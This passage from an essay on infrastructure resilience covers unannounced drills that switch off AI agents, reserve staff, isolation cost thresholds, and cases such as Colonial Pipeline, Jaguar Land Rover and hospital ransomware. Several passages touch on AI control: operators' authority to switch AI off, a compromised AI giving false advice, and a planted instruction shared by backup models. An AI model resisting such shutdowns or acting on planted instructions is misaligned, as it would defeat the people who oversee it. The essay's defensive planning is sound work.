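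Setting priorities no longer helps when there are more urgent cases than staff can handle. A hard freeze might burst enough pipes to produce 400 urgent reports a day. The utility might then have to shut off water to whole districts as a last resort to limit the flooding. Homes could rely on water tankers for a while, but a hospital might have to move its patients.

### Drills that take the AI away

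An owner can test the fallback by switching the AI off without warning. *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), from the investment firm Team8, reports that Visa holds "disaster days" when it deliberately breaks systems to test recovery, and that Netflix disables live servers at random. Healthcare organizations, by contrast, have largely assumed that staff can return to manual work when necessary.

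*Proving human fallback* asks whether an institution could run without AI for 72 hours, under stress, if it had to do so this week. It recommends giving console operators explicit permission to switch the AI off under set conditions, such as corrupted sensor data or advice that conflicts with what they can see, so that they don't have to wait for a distant AI team.

At the water utility, a supervisor might disable the agents' credentials at 10:00 on an ordinary weekday without telling the staff. An observer would watch for urgent cases that the staff missed and end the drill if anyone was in danger. It should last through at least one change of shift, because the next team may not know the procedure. The observer would record:

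- how long the staff took to notice, and who ordered the fallback
- how long they took to bring the service under stable control
- how many urgent cases they handled in time, and how many errors they made compared with a normal day
- which tasks stopped even though nobody had listed them as depending on AI
- how long the staff could have continued

The utility also needs to know what share of its staff has ever taken part. When the utility restores the AI, the essay recommends using it only for advice at first, while people keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

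A surprise drill could cause an accident at a chemical plant, so operators should start with a simulator and then run an announced test. The essay proposes a target, such as stabilizing a unit within 30 minutes without AI. The crew in its fictional exercise guesses that it would need 15 to 30 minutes, but it could take considerably longer, and only a drill can measure the actual time.

A compromised AI may also stay online and give bad advice, which calls for a different drill. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. An instructor could insert a few false recommendations and count how many the staff catch. A reader asked what an extra drill would cost and achieve, and the essay's author replied that this would probably vary by sector and could be a useful next step.

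### How many people to keep in reserve

One objection is that paying people to stand by gives up much of what the AI saves. If each employee handles ten cases a day, the 900 daily cases that the agents took over once took 90 people. Keeping all 90 would cancel the savings in wages.

But the utility doesn't need all 90 people, because the ten it still employs can barely cover the 150 urgent cases if sorting takes a minute per case. Those ten aren't idle on a normal day, when they handle 100 cases, and the utility could keep them in practice by including some of the agents' usual work. If it cut the staff to five, about three would be left after sorting, and they could handle fewer than 60 urgent cases. The objection is therefore a strong one against keeping enough people for the full service, but it has little force if the utility keeps only enough for the essential part.

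AI might also run the fallback better than people. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes "zero-touch recovery", in which systems fix common failures themselves and people handle only new ones. This approach is persuasive for a broken server, because software can move the work elsewhere before anyone reads the alarm. Even HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, which calls for manual overrides, concedes that AI's efficiency gains are large and that some infrastructure needs machine learning.

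A breach is a harder case because the attacker can choose conditions that the designers didn't expect. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI designed to handle statistical uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and with crises outside its training assumptions. They recommend limiting its autonomy. Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar events, but a more capable backup is no safer if it uses the same credentials as the compromised AI or has received the same planted instruction.

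AI is more suitable as a fallback when it is separate from the main AI system. The utility could run a small model from another supplier on its own computer and let it adjust the pumps only within fixed physical limits. It would still need people who can run the pumps on days when neither model is usable. In the earlier example, where some causes of failure affect both models, such a day comes about every 16 months.

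## What degraded operation costs

A utility that keeps people who can run its pumps without AI pays their wages whether or not anything goes wrong. Being ready also requires spending on spare parts, separate networks and drills. Running in a reduced state during an attack adds further costs, as does entering that state when no attack was coming.

Spending on readiness can lower the other two costs, for instance by letting a pipeline keep running through a false alarm. But the company pays for readiness, while its customers often bear much of the cost of a stoppage.

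### The price of being ready

Few public figures exist for the cost of readiness, partly because companies don't report it separately. Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that in 2021 senators asked Joseph Blount, then Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, about the company's cybersecurity budget. He said the company had spent $200 million on IT over five years, but didn't say how much of that went to cybersecurity.

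In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed stricter security rules for electronic health information, including separated networks and procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. It estimated that the rules would cost the health sector about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. Those figures include preventive measures such as encryption, so only part of the money would go toward preparing for a breach.

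Staffing is a large part of what degraded operation costs a town. Visiting Plymouth's 16 water and sewage sites around the clock would take 26 people. At a hypothetical $80,000 each, they would cost about $2.1 million a year, or $26 per resident. Few towns would pay that permanently for a rare emergency.

Owners can also save money by choosing what to protect. According to *How CIOs are already preparing for the next big outage* (Kell, 2026), AtlantiCare, a health system in New Jersey, keeps at least two backups for its clinical systems and core infrastructure. It had considered Microsoft's office tools less critical, and their failure in November 2026 slowed its work. It is now discussing backups for those tools too. The original choice still looks reasonable, since slow office work does much less harm than a failed clinical system.

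### Colonial Pipeline's five days

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on an office computer. The control centre ordered a halt, and staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, Blount (2021) told a House committee that the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. It stopped the fuel to keep the malware out of the control network, though the malware might already have been there.

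Staff had some local lines running manually within hours, but the company did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the shutdown. It could carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so the shutdown delayed roughly half a billion gallons, less whatever staff moved manually.

Blount, who was defending his own company, called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision". He described encrypted office systems, not damaged pipeline controls. The shutdown may have kept the attackers out of the controls, or they may not have reached them anyway. Stopping was defensible given what staff knew at 5:55 that morning, but it is harder to defend how little the company had prepared to restart.

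In 2022, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed penalties of nearly $1 million against Colonial Pipeline. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* quotes the regulator's allegation that Colonial had not tested a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey. The law firm objects that such a penalty complicates an operator's decision to shut down during an attack. But the allegation concerns preparation, which Colonial could have done during normal operations. Testing a manual restart in advance makes a penalty less likely and a shutdown less risky.

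Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, and the Justice Department recovered most of it (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). Drivers faced higher prices and empty filling stations. Colonial transports fuel that other companies own, so its accounts show only a small part of what the shutdown cost.

### Jaguar Land Rover's lost production

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had suffered a cyberattack. JLR (2025) says that its first action was to shut down all its systems worldwide. Factories began a phased restart on 8 October and reached normal production by mid-November. The financial damage lasted longer, as its results for two quarters show:

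| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Result before tax and exceptional items | Same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | £4.9 billion | Down 24% | Loss of £485 million | Profit of £398 million |
| October to December 2025 | £4.5 billion | Down 39% | Loss of £310 million | Profit of £523 million |

Revenue fell by about £1.5 billion in the quarter when production stopped and by about £2.9 billion in the next quarter, although the factories were running again for most of it. JLR (2026) attributes part of the later fall to the time needed to distribute new cars worldwide. It also blames US tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the attack caused only part of each fall.

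The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, tried to isolate the attack's effect. It estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 other organizations, according to Computer Weekly. The centre's report, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, attributes most of the cost to lost output at JLR and its suppliers. JLR's first-quarter accounts list £196 million of direct cyber costs, about a tenth of the centre's estimate, so a company that budgets only for investigators and new computers would leave out most of the loss.

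City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reports that analysts expected JLR to bear more than half the total cost. That would leave hundreds of millions of pounds for others to bear. JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers earlier. It also obtained a £1.5 billion commercial loan with a state guarantee, so taxpayers took on some of the risk but would pay only if JLR defaulted.

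These figures combine the harm from the attack with the harm from shutting everything down. Leaving the systems on might have done more harm. The centre advised companies to divide their systems into compartments, which might have let some factories keep working while others stopped.

### Deaths during hospital ransomware attacks

Lost output can be made up later, at least in part. Hospitals that lose their electronic systems may also treat fewer patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

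To study deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. Ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere during an attack, which would distort a comparison of later arrivals, but the attack could not have affected who had already been admitted. These patients' risk of dying in the hospital rose by 35 to 41%, from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

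The estimate rests on a small number of deaths, so a few that had other causes would change it noticeably. The study is also observational, and something else may have changed at the attacked hospitals at the same time. But the estimate leaves out younger patients and people who died because an ambulance had to drive further, so the true total could well be higher than 67.

A cyberattack on one hospital also strains those nearby. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments during a month-long attack on a nearby health system. Compared with the weeks before the attack, daily patient numbers rose by 15%, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the median wait increased from 21 to 31 minutes. The study covered only one city and made a simple comparison over time, but increases like these are to be expected when other hospitals turn ambulances away.

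The deaths occurred during real attacks, but a hospital that disconnects its own patient records as a precaution would face some of the same danger. A planned disconnection with printed records ready should be safer than a sudden one. If disconnecting carried the full risk of one extra death per 100 patients, a hospital with 200 inpatients would have two extra deaths. Doctors therefore need much stronger evidence of an attack before cutting off patient records than before cutting off office email.

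### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026 many organizations limited their services without knowing of any breach. In 2024 researchers had found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, but thought attackers couldn't use them. In 2026 a team called Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks from those bugs. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) describes months of confidential work to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

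A successful attacker could run code on a server without logging in. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collects that day's warnings, including advice to consider taking services offline until owners could patch them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* adds government sites across Europe.

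Irei asks in a headline whether this was a real emergency or mass hysteria. There was a real threat. Amazon traced one attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after they came out. Whittaker expected a wave of mass hacks but found that none had come at first. Both reports can be true, because the flaws were hard to exploit and many attempts may have failed.

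A great many servers stayed online and unpatched that week without being hacked en masse, so an ordinary site would probably have been safe online for another day. The BBC and Wikipedia, however, are much more attractive targets. The lack of mass hacks also doesn't prove that the closures were unnecessary, because sites that were offline or already patched gave attackers less to hit.

Owners could also reopen once they had installed the fix, so the closures lasted hours or perhaps a day or two. A closure that short is much more likely to be worthwhile than disconnecting because of a general warning that may stay in force for months.

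Some owners could have limited what their site did instead of closing it. Tsai quotes a suggestion to block the type of web form used to upload files, which would have kept the rest of a site working. PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, responding to a related idea, said that the only real remedy was to patch. A news site could protect itself more reliably by serving saved copies of its articles from a server that doesn't run PHP. Readers could still read the news but would lose comments and search.

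The burden fell unevenly here too. Whittaker calls open source projects like PHP "massively underfunded" and notes that large technology companies use the software without paying their share. Millions of site owners then had to deal with an emergency that more maintenance funding might have made less likely.

### When to isolate

An operator can compare the daily cost of isolation with the losses it would prevent. Isolation is worthwhile on a given day if:

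**p × (A − B) > c**

- p is the chance of an attack that day.
- A is the cost of an attack if the operator is still connected.
- B is the cost of the same attack if the operator is already isolated.
- c is the cost of one day of isolation.

Suppose isolation costs $0.5 million a day and would reduce the cost of an attack from $40 million to $10 million (the figures are invented). Isolation saves $30 million if an attack comes, so the operator should isolate when the daily chance of an attack exceeds 0.5 / 30, or about 1.7%.

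A 1.7% daily chance of an attack is a higher bar than it sounds, because it means a roughly 40% chance of an attack within 30 days. Isolating for 90 days, the period that Australia's guidance asks operators to be able to last, would cost $45 million, more than the $30 million isolation saves in a single attack. Being able to run alone for three months is valuable in a war or a long campaign of repeated attacks, but on these figures, isolating for that long isn't justified just because one attack seems likely.

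The single threshold also does not show the large differences between the steps of disconnecting. In the next table, the operator disconnects in three steps that add up to the same $0.5 million a day and the same $30 million saved.

| Step | Added cost per day | Added saving in an attack | Daily chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close remote access | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Cut links to the office network | $90,000 | $12 million | 0.75% |
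| Cut every remaining link | $400,000 | $8 million | 5% |

At a daily chance of 2%, the rule for full isolation favors cutting everything, but the table shows that it is better to stop after the second step, because the last step costs $400,000 a day and saves only $160,000 on average. This is a strong reason to plan isolation in stages.

The calculation should include other people's losses. If isolating means stopping deliveries, as it did at Colonial, and that costs customers $5 million a day, the threshold for full isolation rises from 1.7% to about 18%. If the operator can keep delivering while isolated, and isolation would prevent an attack from costing customers another $300 million, the threshold falls to 0.15%. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore isolate too readily or far too late.

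### Bad estimates and patient attackers

Nobody knows the daily chance of an attack to within a percentage point. An analyst might put it between 0.5% and 5%, and full isolation is well worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.5%. The first step in the table is worthwhile across the whole range, so the operator can take it without a more precise estimate.

Alarms improve the estimate less than people expect. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, and the alarm goes off on 90% of days with an attack and 5% of days without one. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is still only about 1.8%, because days without an attack are so much more common. That just exceeds the threshold, so an operator who follows the rule would isolate for a day about 18 times a year, nearly always for nothing. The needless days would cost about $9 million a year, and the attacks caught would save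 about $10 million. After a dozen false alarms, staff might reasonably stop believing them, which would wipe out the small gain.

Intruders already inside the network can also respond to the rule by waiting when they see the links go down. If they do, the operator spends $45 million on 90 days of isolation, and the attack still costs $40 million after the links are restored. Isolation helps against such an attacker only if the operator uses the time to search, patch and rebuild. It should therefore begin with a list of that work and end when the work is done.

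Another attacker might want to force the operator into isolation. If one strange login triggers three days of isolation, each fake login costs the operator $1.5 million, and 20 of them cost as much as isolation saves in a real attack. AI makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce in bulk. The operator can limit these losses by answering weak signals with the cheap steps, such as closing remote access, which costs $30,000 for three days and gives an attacker little reason to provoke it.

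### Who gets the power and water

When a service can supply less than usual, someone has to choose who goes without. Colonial could not choose which drivers got petrol because it did not own the filling stations. Blount acknowledged that the shutdown led to panic buying, and as a result much of the fuel went to drivers who arrived early, regardless of need.

A power company has more control, but it can only cut off customers separately where there are switches between them. Suppose a hospital needs 2 MW and shares a 10 MW line with shops and houses. Without a switch between them, the company has to supply all 10 MW to keep the hospital on. Five such sites would use 50 MW to serve 10 MW of essential demand. Installing switches beforehand, or giving the hospital its own line, costs more upfront but leaves much more power for everyone else in an emergency.

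Power companies can also rotate the cuts, so that each district loses power for a few hours. Water utilities can't safely do the same, because the loss of pressure could contaminate the pipes. Many water networks also can't favour a hospital, because it shares pipes with the streets around it. The utility may do better to keep the pressure up everywhere and ask residents to use less, and, if that fails, to fill a tank at the hospital by truck.

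Engineers can work out which customers it is possible to prioritise, but they have no special authority to decide who should come first. Official guidance lists military sites among the critical customers. Giving a base priority over a nursing home may be right in a war but hard to justify during a criminal ransomware attack. A list can also miss people whose needs the operators don't know about, such as someone who uses a breathing machine at home. Elected officials should set the order in advance and publish as much of it as they safely can, so that patients who are not on the list know this and can at least buy a backup battery.

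### Small utilities

The strongest objection to this preparation is that many utilities can't afford it. Suppose the basic equipment, such as spare controllers and separate switches, costs any utility $170,000 (another invented figure). Clayton County's water authority, with nearly 300,000 customers, would pay less than $1 per customer. Braham, with about 1,700 people, would pay $100 per resident.

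Graduated plans partly address the objection. Taking a controller off the public internet, printing the isolation plan and practising with the pump's manual switch mostly require staff time. These steps would have helped against the Minnesota attacks of July 2026. But they don't provide a spare controller or a second operator, so a small town that has done everything it can afford may still fail in a long emergency.

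Towns can save money by sharing equipment and expertise. If ten towns use the same model of controller and share two spares instead of keeping one each, they buy eight fewer. They can also split the wages of an engineer whom none could employ alone. Sharing works well for ordinary breakdowns, but an attack that disabled a controller in every town at once would leave eight towns waiting for a replacement. Towns should share what they are unlikely to all need at once, such as training and plan-writing, but each should keep its own spares for any part whose failure would stop its water within a day.

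The remaining option is public money, and there is a good case for it because a town's neighbours and hospital patients benefit from its readiness without paying its water bills. But the sums have been small. A US grant programme created in 2021 set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments, with at least a quarter for rural areas. Split evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, the entire sum would have given each about $20,000, or $5,000 a year.

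The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began a 100-day project in September 2026 on AI disruption of "cyber-poor" operators of services that people's lives depend on. Its *100 Days Later* (2026) says the institute will present its recommendations to policymakers on 9 December.

Any new funding would have to continue after the equipment arrives. A one-off grant can pay for Braham's spare controller, but the city would still need someone to update the device's program after every change at the plant.
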